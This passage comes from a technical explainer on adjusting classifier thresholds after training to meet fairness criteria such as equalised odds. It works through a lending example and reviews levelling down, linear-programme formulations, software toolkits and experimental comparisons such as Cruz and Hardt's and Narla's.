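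### Levelling down

The best rule at w = 0.9 closes the TPR gap by lowering group A's TPR from 0.80 to 0.60. Compared with the shared middle threshold, the lender rejects 100 more applicants in group A who would have repaid and avoids 50 bad loans in that group. Group B doesn't benefit, because its decisions stay the same.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this kind of levelling down is common in fair machine learning and rarely justified. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than white patients. Its designers can label more Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. The loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable before the gap closes. The designers could still close it by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low-risk, but then more white patients would have undetected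 cancer and no Black patient would be better off.

This happens because equality doesn't specify a level, so designers choose the shared rate that preserves the most accuracy. Changing decisions about doubtful cases in both groups usually loses the least accuracy. The lender could close its TPR gap by raising group B's TPR to 0.80, which would give an error of 28%, or by lowering group A's to 0.60, which would give 22.5%.

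When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from Fairlearn and AIF360, the fairness methods raised the relevant rate in the worse-served group and lowered it in the better-served one. Whether a rule levels down depends on which rule it is compared with. The lender's fewest-mistakes rule uses the high threshold in group B, which gives a TPR of 0.40 there. Compared with that rule, the rule for w = 0.9 approves 40 more repayers in group B and 100 fewer in group A.

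A loss in one group is easier to defend if another group gains from it. In *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), giving training examples different weights cut the false-negative rate by 11.2 points in minority groups where the predicted event was less common, but raised the rate by 3.6 and 5.3 points in two groups where the event was more common. This transfer of errors may or may not be acceptable, but it isn't levelling down, because some groups gained.

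Mittelstadt and colleagues allow some exceptions. Taking away an entrenched advantage can open up access to something scarce, such as university places, or serve as a protest. Benton County in Oregon, for example, stopped issuing any marriage licences until the courts had decided whether same-sex couples could marry, which put pressure on the state without insulting anyone. But detecting cancer in one patient doesn't prevent detecting it in another, and developers seldom offer either justification.

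Levelling down also occurs in deployed systems. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to deliver certain ads more evenly across groups. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measured, but it also made ads more expensive, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The study recommends that future regulation address levelling down explicitly.

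### Minimum rates and other remedies

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate for every group. Lowering group A's TPR can't help group B to reach a minimum, so there is no reason to do it. The toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) supports such minimums, and has a separate option that forces any change to level up. For the lender, the rules with the fewest mistakes are:

| Minimum TPR | Group A (FPR, TPR) | Group B (FPR, TPR) | Repayers approved in B | Defaulters approved in B | Error |
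|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.15, 0.60) | 120 | 120 | 20% |
| 0.70 | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.275, 0.70) | 140 | 220 | 24% |
| 0.80 | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.40, 0.80) | 160 | 320 | 28% |

Beyond 0.60, every 20 extra loans to repayers in group B come with 100 loans to people who default. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that levelling up usually reduces accuracy more than ordinary methods do for the same degree of equality. That trade-off may be worthwhile in cancer screening, where a false positive means another scan, but defaults can hurt borrowers as well as lenders. A minimum TPR also does not limit false positives. If the lender added a maximum FPR of 0.20 to the minimum TPR of 0.80, it could not satisfy both in group B.

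Another proposal is to do as well as possible for the worst-off group, which depends on what "worst-off" means. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) notes that the usual version, minimax fairness, assumes that all harm comes from inaccuracy. The lender's lowest possible error is 20% in group A and 16% in group B, so minimax fairness would treat group A as worse off. It would permit the high threshold in group B, which refuses 60% of that group's repayers. If the lender instead maximised only the lowest TPR, it would approve everyone. Minimum rates raise a similar question, because levelling up doesn't specify what should reach the minimum, as *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) observes.

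Keeping error in the objective also gives some protection, because each repayer the lender refuses counts as an error. With w = 0.5 and L = 0.15, the lender keeps the shared middle threshold and levels nobody down. But this protects large groups better than small ones. If group A had only 50 repayers among 2,000 applicants, refusing them would add little to the error, and the lender would refuse them for the sake of equality once L × w passed 0.025 instead of 0.25.

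A more direct remedy keeps the gaps in the objective but forbids changes that make any group worse off than before. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) warns that a penalty on an absolute gap can favour increasing harm to the less-harmed group, and studies policies that keep each group's harm at or below its baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, which rules out achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off.

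Suppose the lender starts from the shared middle threshold and may not lower either group's TPR. At L = 1 and w = 0.5, the best rule leaves group A unchanged and moves group B to an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.64. This closes the FPR gap and reduces the TPR gap from 0.20 to 0.16. In group B, eight more repayers and 40 more defaulters get loans. The error is 21.6%, compared with 23.75% for exact equality. At w = 0.9, the lender uses the low threshold for group B, and the error is 28%.

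## How is a combined objective optimised after training?

The lender's example has only three thresholds per group, so the lender can easily compare the options by hand. A real score can have thousands, and the lender then needs an algorithm to find the rule with the lowest combined objective.

Searching over thresholds directly is awkward because a gap changes in jumps. Group B has 200 repayers, so its TPR changes by 0.005 whenever the threshold passes one repayer's score, and it stays the same between scores. Many optimisation methods follow a function's slope downhill, but here the slope is zero almost everywhere.

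The gaps are also not convex, so a search can get stuck far from the best answer. With one shared threshold, the lender's TPR gap is 0 if it approves everyone, 0.15 at the low threshold, 0.20 at the middle and high thresholds, and 0 again if it refuses everyone. A convex function that is 0 at both ends can't rise above 0 in between. A method that only takes steps that shrink the gap could start at the high threshold and end up refusing everyone.

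The lender could instead try every combination of one option for group A and one for group B. Each group has five options (three thresholds, approving everyone and refusing everyone), which gives 25 pairs. At L = 1 and w = 0.5, the best pair is the high threshold in group A and the middle one in group B, but it is still worse than the earlier lottery that achieves exact equality.

Lotteries also make the problem easier to solve, because random mixing makes the set of (FPR, TPR) points that each group can reach convex. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) uses this property. The lender can choose a point for each group first and work out the thresholds afterwards.

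### The linear programme

The four rates are now the unknowns, along with two extra variables, u and v, which stand for the sizes of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. Group A's repayers and defaulters are each 25% of all applicants, and group B's are 10% and 40%. The lender minimises

0.25 × [1 − TPR(A)] + 0.25 × FPR(A) + 0.10 × [1 − TPR(B)] + 0.40 × FPR(B) + L × [w × u + (1 − w) × v]

subject to these conditions:

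- u ≥ TPR(A) − TPR(B) and u ≥ TPR(B) − TPR(A)
- v ≥ FPR(A) − FPR(B) and v ≥ FPR(B) − FPR(A)
- TPR(A) is at most 6 × FPR(A), 0.4 + 2 × FPR(A), 0.7 + 0.5 × FPR(A) and 0.9 + 0.1 × FPR(A)
- TPR(B) is at most 8 × FPR(B), 0.3 + 2 × FPR(B), 0.48 + 0.8 × FPR(B) and 0.667 + 0.333 × FPR(B)
- every rate is between 0 and 1, and neither group's TPR is below its FPR

The first two conditions replace the absolute values, which a linear programme can't contain. Because u adds to the objective, the best solution gives u the smallest value the conditions allow. This value is the larger of the two differences, which equals the absolute gap. The next two conditions describe the straight edges of each group's ROC hull.

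At L = 1 and w = 0.1, the solution is again (0.15, 0.70) for group A and (0.15, 0.60) for group B. The lender then turns each point into thresholds and lotteries as described earlier.

The lender can also penalise the larger gap instead of a weighted sum of the two. To do this, it adds a variable z to the objective and requires z ≥ u and z ≥ v. The Euclidean distance isn't linear, so a linear programme can't include it, but it is convex, so standard convex optimisation software can handle it.

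### A penalty or a limit?

The lender can instead minimise only the error and require each gap to stay within a tolerance. The programme is the same except that u and v become fixed numbers. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives this version for any number of groups, with one tolerance for both gaps. For the lender, this version produces the following rules.

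| Tolerance for each gap | Group A (FPR, TPR) | Group B (FPR, TPR) | Error | m₁ | m₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.15, 0.60) | (0.15, 0.60) | 23.75% | 0.25 or more | 0.25 or more |
| 0.02 | (0.13, 0.62) | (0.15, 0.60) | 22.75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | (0.125, 0.65) | (0.15, 0.60) | 21.9% | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.10 | (0.15, 0.70) | (0.15, 0.60) | 21.25% | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.30 | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.10, 0.50) | 19% | 0.10 | 0 |
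| 0.40 or more | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.05, 0.40) | 18% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show the multipliers, which connect the two forms. Each multiplier is the rate at which the error would fall if the lender slightly relaxed the limit on the TPR gap (m₁) or the FPR gap (m₀). If the lender removes the limits and minimises the error plus m₁ × |TPR gap| + m₀ × |FPR gap|, the same rule is optimal. In the earlier notation, m₁ is L × w and m₀ is L × (1 − w). Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, prove that such multipliers exist for several fairness measures and any number of groups.

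Equal tolerances don't imply equal weights. With both tolerances at 0.05, the FPR gap is 0.025, so its limit has no effect and its multiplier is zero. The matching penalty has L = 0.125 and w = 1, which puts all the weight on the TPR gap.

When a score takes few values, minimising the penalised objective may not give the intended gap. With L = 0.125 and w = 1, the rule for a tolerance of 0.05 has the lowest objective, but so does every other mix of the high and middle thresholds in group A, so software could return any of them. Raising L slightly makes the TPR gap jump to zero, and lowering it slightly makes the gap jump to 0.20. If a policy limits gaps to 0.05, the lender should set that limit directly and use the multipliers to see how much it worsens the rest of the objective.

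Solving the programme for a series of tolerances gives a frontier, which shows the lowest possible error at each size of gap. Cruz and Hardt use steps of 0.01, which would mean solving 41 small programmes for the lender. With a separate tolerance for each gap, the frontier becomes a surface. Covering TPR gaps up to 0.40 and FPR gaps up to 0.15 at the same step size would take 656 programmes, which is still little computation.

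The frontier gets steeper as the gaps shrink. Between tolerances of 0.40 and 0.20, each reduction of 0.01 adds 2 mistakes among the lender's 2,000 applicants, while below 0.033 each adds 10. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban prove in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that the frontier for a single gap is always convex, so equal reductions in the gap never add fewer mistakes as it shrinks.

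All of this takes the lender's score as given. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) tries to estimate the best tradeoff between fairness and accuracy that any model could achieve, using labels that record a probability for each person instead of a yes or no.

A method can also treat deviation from equalised odds as the objective and another fairness requirement as the limit. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) require positive decisions to be equally reliable in every group, and negative decisions too. This generally rules out equalised odds, so they look for the rule that meets the requirement and deviates least from equalised odds.

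### What happens to the thresholds

If the score is a calibrated probability, the multipliers also give a formula for each group's threshold. Suppose group A has both the higher TPR and the higher FPR. Let s be +1 for group A and −1 for group B. For each group, let p₁ be the share of all applicants who belong to that group and repay, and let p₀ be the share who belong to it and default.

Consider an applicant with score r who makes up a tiny share, e, of the pool. Approving this person instead of refusing them has three effects:

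- The error changes by e × (1 − 2r), because approval is a mistake with probability 1 − r and refusal is a mistake with probability r.
- The group's TPR rises by e × r ÷ p₁.
- The group's FPR rises by e × (1 − r) ÷ p₀.

A rise in group A's rates widens the gaps, and a rise in group B's narrows them. The penalised objective therefore changes by

e × [1 − 2r + s × m₁ × r ÷ p₁ + s × m₀ × (1 − r) ÷ p₀]

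The lender should approve the applicant if the bracket is negative. Collecting the terms in r gives the rule: approve if

r > (1 + s × m₀ ÷ p₀) ÷ (2 − s × m₁ ÷ p₁ + s × m₀ ÷ p₀)

This assumes the denominator is positive. If it isn't, the penalty outweighs the score, and the lender refuses everyone in group A or approves everyone in group B. When both multipliers are zero, the threshold is the usual 1/2.

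To apply the formula to the lender, treat the repayment rate in each band of scores as the calibrated score:

| Band | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Above the high threshold | 86% | 67% |
| Between high and middle | 67% | 33% |
| Between middle and low | 33% | 17% |
| Below the low threshold | 9% | 8% |

With m₁ = 0.125 and m₀ = 0, the threshold is 1 ÷ (2 − 0.125 ÷ 0.25) = 0.667 for group A and 1 ÷ (2 + 0.125 ÷ 0.10) = 0.308 for group B. The lender approves group B's top two bands. In group A, it approves the top band and is indifferent about the next one, whose repayment rate equals the threshold. Approving a random share of that band can bring the TPR gap to 0.05. In *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, Alabdulmohsin (2020) proves more generally that the best fair rule uses group thresholds, possibly with randomisation for people exactly at the threshold.

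Menon and Williamson (2017) showed in *The cost of fairness in classification* that some fairness measures act like penalties on particular mistakes, so the best rule still compares a probability with a threshold, but the threshold can vary from person to person. Zeng and colleagues derived explicit thresholds using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result on the most powerful test with a given false-alarm rate. Dividing the top and bottom of their formula for equalised odds by p₁ × p₀ gives the formula above.

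Their claim that such thresholds are optimal for every positive tolerance if scores vary continuously can't be true in general. Suppose group A's ROC curve lies well above group B's, and the lender allows gaps of at most 0.01. As with exact equality, fixed thresholds work only where the curves are close enough, which means approving almost nobody or almost everybody. A lottery in group A gives a much lower error.

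At a tolerance of 0.02, the formula gives the lender no threshold for group A. Group A then has the higher TPR but the lower FPR, so m₀ enters with the opposite sign, and the threshold is (1 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1 − 1), or 0 ÷ 0. With these values, the lender is indifferent between approving and rejecting anyone in group A. The linear programme still gives the right rates, and it doesn't need a calibrated score. The formula is more useful for looser tolerances, or when only one gap matters.

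For a single gap, the lender needs to find only one multiplier. The gap shrinks steadily as the multiplier grows, so Zeng and colleagues estimate each person's probability and then search for the multiplier's value. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues do something similar for equal opportunity, using labelled data to learn the probabilities and unlabelled data to set the thresholds. Unlabelled data is enough for the second step because the number of positives above any cut-off can be estimated from calibrated scores.

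*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) applies the thresholds to log-odds and adjusts them all with one parameter, so an operator can change the balance between error and the chosen gap without retraining. One parameter is enough for equal opportunity or predictive equality, but trading the two gaps against each other requires a second parameter.

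### What the software optimises

Few tools let users set a weight for each gap. *OxonFair* searches a grid of threshold combinations, with one threshold per group, to optimise almost any objective based on the four outcome counts while keeping another measure within a limit. A user could write the lender's combined objective as a custom measure. The toolkit returns the chosen rule and the whole frontier. If no thresholds meet the limit, it returns those that come closest.

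*OxonFair*'s search is fast because it sorts each group's scores once and keeps running totals of positives and negatives, rather than going through the data again for each threshold. It can also use data that the model hasn't seen in training. This helps when a model has memorised its training data, because it makes no mistakes there and any gaps appear only on new data. *OxonFair* acknowledges that Cruz and Hardt's randomised method dominates a single threshold per group, and offers a randomised extension.

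Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer aims for exact equality. For equalised odds, it looks for the best shared point, as Hardt and colleagues do. It tries about 1,000 FPR values and chooses the one with the highest accuracy or balanced accuracy. It then brings groups with better curves down to that point by ignoring some people's scores and giving them random predictions with a fixed probability of being positive. In the documentation's example, which predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital, it ignores the scores of 44.5% of Asian patients and gives those patients a positive prediction with probability 51.1%.

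For the lender, this method ignores the scores of about 18% of group A and approves 15% of those people at random. Group A's rates are the same as under the earlier lottery, but this method approves about 7 of the 275 applicants below the low threshold, a band where only 9% repay. The earlier lottery approves none of them. Fairlearn 0.13.0 added a tolerance setting for other criteria, but not for equalised odds.

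Cruz and Hardt wrote the error-parity package partly because popular software lacked an efficient way to relax the constraint. Its documentation, socialfoundations' *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer*, describes settings for the tolerance, the penalties for false positives and false negatives, and the measure of distance between two groups' ROC points. The default measure is the larger of the two gaps, and the alternatives include their sum and the Euclidean distance. The package doesn't offer a separate weight or tolerance for each gap, but Jiang and Dobriban's method allows separate tolerances.

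MathWorks' fairnessThresholder takes a cruder approach. Among the people whose predicted labels are least certain, it gives the reference group negative decisions and everyone else positive ones. It optimises only the cutoff for counting a prediction as uncertain. If the lender counts scores between 0.3 and 0.7 as uncertain, it refuses group A's middle two bands and approves group B's top two, which happens to be the best rule for equal opportunity.

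With limits of 0.05, or exact equality in Fairlearn's case, these methods lead the lender to the following rules:

| Method | Limit | Group A (FPR, TPR) | Group B (FPR, TPR) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search, one threshold per group | Larger gap at most 0.05 | (0.10, 0.60) | (0.15, 0.60) | 22.5% |
| Fairlearn | No gap | (0.15, 0.60) | (0.15, 0.60) | 23.75% |
| error-parity, default | Larger gap at most 0.05 | (0.125, 0.65) | (0.15, 0.60) | 21.9% |
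| error-parity, sum of gaps | Sum at most 0.05 | (0.10, 0.60) | (0.15, 0.60) | 22.5% |
| MathWorks | Average gap at most 0.05 | (0.10, 0.60) | (0.15, 0.60) | 22.5% |

Jang, Shi and Wang (2021), in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, smooth out the jumps by fitting smooth curves to the score distributions of each group's positives and negatives. The rates then change gradually with the thresholds, and an algorithm can improve the thresholds step by step without going back to the data. The objective is the squared error rate plus a constant times the sum of the squared gaps, and users can give each gap its own constant.

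Squaring the gaps gives more weight to the larger one. The lender's gaps of 0.20 and 0.05 contribute 0.04 and 0.0025, so the larger gap counts 16 times as much as the smaller one, rather than 4 times. As a gap approaches zero, reducing it further barely lowers the objective, so this method tends to leave a small gap wherever closing it completely would reduce accuracy. Smoothing doesn't make the problem convex, and the convergence proof doesn't guarantee the best possible thresholds. The result also depends on how well the smooth curves fit the scores.

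Score-projection methods change the scores instead of the thresholds, keeping the new scores as close as possible to the old ones while meeting a fairness condition. In 2021, Wei and colleagues derived the best transformation for fairness conditions on average scores. Equal averages don't guarantee equal error rates, so the lender still has to check the error rates of the final decisions.

### Many groups

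A grid search becomes slow as the number of groups grows. With 100 possible thresholds per group, two groups have 10,000 combinations and five have 10 billion. In a test on census data with demographic parity as the target, *OxonFair*'s search took 0.04 seconds for two groups, 0.79 for four and 43 for five.

A linear programme grows much more slowly, because each new group adds only two rates. Comparing every pair of groups would still take many inequalities, so Jiang and Dobriban use a central value for each rate instead. All the groups' TPRs are within 0.05 of each other exactly when some value lies within 0.025 of every one of them. For ten groups, this replaces 90 inequalities for each rate with 20. Solving the programme also sets the central value, so nobody has to pick a reference group.

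The same method can also limit differences in PPV. The PPV is a ratio of rates, so the condition isn't linear, but it becomes linear once the central PPV is fixed. Jiang and Dobriban therefore solve the programme for a range of central values and keep the best result.

When several characteristics matter, someone has to decide what counts as a group. Four racial categories and two sexes give eight combined groups, such as Black women, or six overlapping groups if the lender checks race and sex separately. Yang and colleagues focus on the combined groups because limiting the gaps between them also limits the gaps by race and by sex, while the reverse isn't always true. Their rule has a multiplier for each group, and each multiplier can be positive or negative.

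### When the group is unknown at decision time

Most of these methods require the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision. If the lender knows the group only for applicants in its past records, it can use the probability that a new applicant belongs to each group. The derivation above still works, except that approving someone raises both groups' expected rates a little. Zeng and colleagues give the resulting rule for a single gap.

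Take an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying, and suppose again that m₁ = 0.125 and m₀ = 0. Approval adds 1 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.20 to the objective through the error. If the applicant has an 80% chance of being in group B, and would be equally likely to repay in either group, approval also changes the TPR gap by

0.20 × 0.40 ÷ 0.25 − 0.80 × 0.40 ÷ 0.10 = −2.88

As before, these figures are multiples of the applicant's share of the pool. Multiplying by 0.125 gives −0.36, so the total is −0.16 and the lender approves the loan. If the chance of being in group B is only 20%, the total is +0.26 and the lender refuses. Menon and Williamson suggest building such a rule by training one model to predict the label and another to predict the group, then combining them.

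The rule helps people who resemble group B, whether or not they belong to it. A group B applicant with an unusual profile may get no benefit, while a group A applicant who looks typical of group B may get a loan.

When people's groups are not recorded, *OxonFair* predicts each person's group and sets a threshold for each predicted group. It chooses those thresholds to reduce the gaps between the true groups, which are recorded in the validation data. For neural networks, it can subtract a weighted prediction of the group from the score and merge the score and group predictions into a single model. Jang and colleagues' method can also search for one threshold for everyone, with some loss of both accuracy and fairness.

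*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) avoids predicting the group. Its method applies to models that use the group as an input, and runs the model once as if the applicant were in group A and once as if they were in group B, then averages the two scores. This removes the group's direct effect on the score, but it doesn't minimise any chosen combination of the gaps and has no weights to set.

If the lender's model never used the group, the two scores are identical and averaging them changes nothing. If the model used the group to correct for a feature that understates group B's chances of repaying, averaging removes part of that correction and could widen the gaps. Arévalo and Oliva prove that the method reduces the equalised-odds gap under certain assumptions, so a lender would need to check its own error rates before relying on the method.

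## How well does adjustment after training work in experiments?

Post-processing can only use the information left in a model's scores or decisions. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) showed in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that this can be far too little.

In lending terms, their first example has two groups of equal size. In one, 90% of people repay, and in the other 10% do. The lender also knows who has savings. In both groups, 80% of repayers have savings and 20% of defaulters do.

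The rule with the fewest mistakes ignores savings. It approves everyone in the first group and refuses everyone in the second, and it is wrong about 10% of people. Post-processing can't repair this rule, because its decisions depend only on the applicant's group. Any adjusted rule must give everyone in a group the same chance of a loan, so equalising the error rates means giving all applicants the same chance, which is wrong half the time. Approving exactly the people with savings would satisfy equalised odds, with an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.80 in both groups, and would be wrong about only 20% of people.

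The problem disappears if the model outputs accurate probabilities of repayment instead of decisions:

| | Savings | No savings |
|---|---|---|
| High-repayment group | 97% | 69% |
| Low-repayment group | 31% | 3% |

A threshold of 80% in the first group and 20% in the second approves exactly the people with savings. This fits Hardt and colleagues' proof that post-processing an ideal score gives the best possible equalised-odds rule.

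Real scores aren't ideal, however. In Woodworth and colleagues' second example, the model is too simple because it can use only one input. Training selects the group, which predicts repayment slightly better than savings do. Everyone in one group then scores 0.9 and everyone in the other scores 0.1, so no choice of thresholds can recover the information about savings. Woodworth and colleagues concluded that fairness has to be part of training. They proposed training with an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data and correcting the result on the other half. They also proved that finding the best fair classifier is computationally intractable in general.

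### Cruz and Hardt's test

Cruz and Hardt tested whether such failures occur on real data. By 2023, hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on post-processing, but many of their comparisons contained one of two errors.

One error was to compare methods at different gap sizes. Researchers usually applied post-processing to reach exact equality, while the competing method left a small gap. In the running example, a competitor with gaps of up to 0.05 and an error of 22.5% would look better than exact post-processing, which has an error of 23.75%. But post-processing that also allows gaps of up to 0.05 has an error of 21.9%.

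The other error was to compare methods that started from different models. If a new method uses a better model than the post-processing it is compared with, it may get better results because its scores are more accurate, even if it is worse at closing gaps.

Cruz and Hardt dealt with the second error by "unprocessing" every model. They kept each model's scores and chose the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. If a competing method had produced the lender's equalised-odds rule, unprocessing would replace it with the rule that makes the fewest mistakes, and the error would fall from 23.75% to 18%. Unprocessing shows how good the underlying scores are, so models trained with and without fairness constraints can be compared.

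The main experiments used five prediction tasks from American census surveys, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. The tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage, and the groups were the four largest racial categories. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 50 versions of each of 20 algorithms. Four of the algorithms were ordinary methods, such as logistic regression and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The others combined these with five fairness methods that change the training data or the training procedure. Including further tests on two racial groups and on a survey of medical spending, they trained about 11,000 models in 11 evaluations.

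For each task, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of its fairness. They fitted its group thresholds on validation data at a series of tolerances, then measured the results on separate test data. At every size of gap, this single post-processed model matched or beat all 1,000 models, within the 95% confidence intervals.

On three of the five census tasks, however, the most accurate model already used one of the other fairness methods. Two of these models were trained on data from which a fairness method had removed correlations with race, and the third came from a method that constrains training. These methods produced better scores for post-processing to work with. One possible reason is computing time, since one of the fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

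Cruz and Hardt concluded that Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples don't arise in the data they studied, perhaps because gradient boosting gets close to the ideal score on tabular data of this kind. They didn't test image or text data.

### What later work confirmed and limited

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) reconciles the theory with the experiments by citing a proof by Globus-Harris and colleagues that post-processing does as well as fair training if the original score is "multicalibrated". Roughly, this means that the score is right on average within each group and within the subgroups that the competing models could pick out. The score in Woodworth and colleagues' second example is not multicalibrated. It gives everyone in the low-repayment group a 10% chance of repaying, which is right on average for the group, but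 31% of the people with savings in that group repay.

Xian and Zhao also show that errors in the score can reduce accuracy more when the tolerance is small. A lender using a mediocre score may therefore get reasonably good accuracy at a tolerance of 0.05 but poor accuracy at zero.

Another response is to change what post-processing optimises. *FRAPPE* (2023) trains a correction to a finished model, using the kind of objective that other methods use during training. In its experiments, the corrected models traded off fairness and error as well as models trained to be fair, and the correction can be applied without knowing anyone's group.

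Some comparisons still favour training. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports that equalised-odds post-processing was 80.3% accurate on a standard census income data set, while its own training method was 83.3% accurate with a similar gap in error rates (2.3 percentage points against 2.1). But it compares the methods at only one trade-off between accuracy and fairness each and doesn't unprocess the models, so some of the difference may come from better scores. This is the second error that Cruz and Hardt describe.

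A firmer limit is the type of output the system has to produce. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten fairness methods, including Cruz and Hardt's, for both yes-or-no decisions and scores. One test of decisions required every group's approval rate to be within 10% of the overall rate. Only Cruz and Hardt's method, with 77.5% accuracy, and one other, with 49.6%, met this requirement. A model with no fairness method was 78.8% accurate.

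The result was very different for scores. Without any fairness method, a randomly chosen positive case had a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one 81% of the time. With Cruz and Hardt's method under equal opportunity, this fell to about 70%, while the best training methods stayed at 81%. Post-processing of this kind produces decisions, so it suits an automatic lender better than a judge or doctor who wants to see a score and then decide. Defrance and colleagues reported these results for demographic parity and equal opportunity, so the results are indirect evidence about equalised odds.

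*OxonFair* tests adjustment on images and text, but only for the TPR gap. On photographs of celebrities, its thresholds cut the average gap between men and women from 16.5 to 3.2 percentage points across 14 attributes, with higher accuracy than the other fairness methods tested. The results were weaker for detecting hate speech in Twitter posts. The toolkit kept the gap between men and women below 5 points on the validation data, but in two of three versions the gap was above 7 points on the test data. Using people's recorded gender instead of a prediction did not reliably improve the results, so the more likely cause is that the data contained few positive cases.

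### One tool in eight evaluations

Cruz and Hardt tuned their models carefully. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer to models with default settings, which is closer to everyday use. The eight evaluations draw on seven independent sources, because two used the same law-school data.

The table shows the equalised-odds difference between the most and least favoured groups before and after post-processing for equalised odds. A random forest is a model that averages many decision trees.

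| Data | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.701 → 0.654 | 0.686 → 0.731 | 1.000 → 0.659 |
| Census income | 0.728 → 0.314 | 0.732 → 0.836 | 0.767 → 0.417 |
| Law school, first evaluation | 0.543 → 0.060 | not tested | 0.528 → 0.007 |
| Law school, second evaluation | 0.543 → 0.061 | 0.524 → 0.472 | 0.518 → 0.016 |
| Consumer loans | 0.038 → 0.047 | not tested | 0.053 → 0.049 |
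| Agricultural loans | 0.005 → 0.047 | not tested | 0.073 → 0.177 |
| Healthcare use | 0.034 → 0.030 | 0.053 → 0.071 | 0.056 → 0.039 |
| School mathematics | 0.204 → 0.188 | 0.263 → 0.180 | 0.314 → 0.114 |

The gap shrank in 15 of the 21 cases and grew in six. It shrank in 12 of the 14 cases that started above 0.2, but in only three of the seven that started below 0.1. On a further set of credit-card data, all three models started with gaps below 0.02, and the gaps grew. A lender whose gaps are already small therefore has little to gain from this tool and may widen them by using it.

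The law-school results are impressive, but they are counted twice because both evaluations use law-school data. They make up five of the 14 cases with large initial gaps. The evaluations prepared the data differently, including whether the model could use race as an input, but their results for logistic regression and gradient boosting are nearly the same.

Narla also found that identical runs gave different results, even when each model's random seed was fixed. The cause was the random draw in Fairlearn's method, which has a separate seed that users must set.

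### When one person decides the result

The COMPAS baseline for gradient boosting is 1.000, the worst possible disparity, because some groups in the test data are very small. There were only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and an error rate for a single person can only be 0 or 1. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people removes eight of the 1,235 defendants and lowers the baseline to 0.296.

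Groups this small affect every COMPAS figure in the table and nearly all of the census figures. So the apparent improvement from 1.000 to 0.659 doesn't show whether post-processing helped the larger groups, and the apparent harm to the random forests on these two data sets is just as doubtful. Narla's recalculation for equalised odds covers only the COMPAS baseline.

A minimum group size is a sensible precaution, but for equalised odds it should apply separately to positives and negatives. In a group of 30 people with a base rate of 20%, only six are positive. Changing the decision for one of those six changes the TPR by 0.17, which is more than many of the gaps in the table.

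### Why thresholds need fresh data

Narla fitted the thresholds on the same records used to train the models, as Fairlearn's documented examples do. This is a particular problem for random forests, which can almost memorise their training data. Narla's random forest was 100% accurate on the school training records and 99.6% on the healthcare training records.

A model that fits its training data almost perfectly has almost no gaps between groups on that data. Many different thresholds look equally good there, because almost every positive scores above them and almost every negative scores below. Among new applicants, the scores of positives and negatives overlap much more, so a choice of threshold that made no difference in training can produce a large gap.

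*OxonFair* describes a decision tree trained with a fairness method that works during training. The tree had perfect accuracy and no gap in true-positive rate on its training data, but 81% accuracy and a gap of 8.8 percentage points on new data. When the toolkit instead chose thresholds on validation data, the gap on new data was 1.1 points, with the same accuracy. For a model predicting complications after heart attacks, the gap fell from 11.8 to 2.9 points, while accuracy fell from 89% to 87%.

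The remedy is to divide the data into three parts, one for training the model, one for choosing the thresholds and one for testing the result. Jiang and Dobriban, for example, use 30%, 35% and 35%. Each step then has less data, which matters most for small groups.

### The separate results for demographic parity

Narla also ran the tool with demographic parity as the target, and most of the study's checks concern those runs. Post-processing reduced the gap in approval rates in nine of the 14 cases with a starting gap above 0.2 and increased it in three of the four with a starting gap below 0.05. After Narla dropped groups of fewer than 30 people, the number of gaps above 0.2 that shrank rose from nine to 13.

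The remaining exception was the random forest for school mathematics, where post-processing had increased the gap from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla chose the thresholds on a held-out quarter of the training data, the gap fell to 0.007. For the healthcare random forest, the original thresholds had also increased the gap, to 0.253, while the held-out thresholds reduced it to 0.037. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, the held-out thresholds gave smaller improvements than the original ones.

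These checks make it plausible that some of the failures under equalised odds also came from how Narla fitted the thresholds or measured the gaps, but they don't prove it, because the two targets require different thresholds.

### Two changes at once

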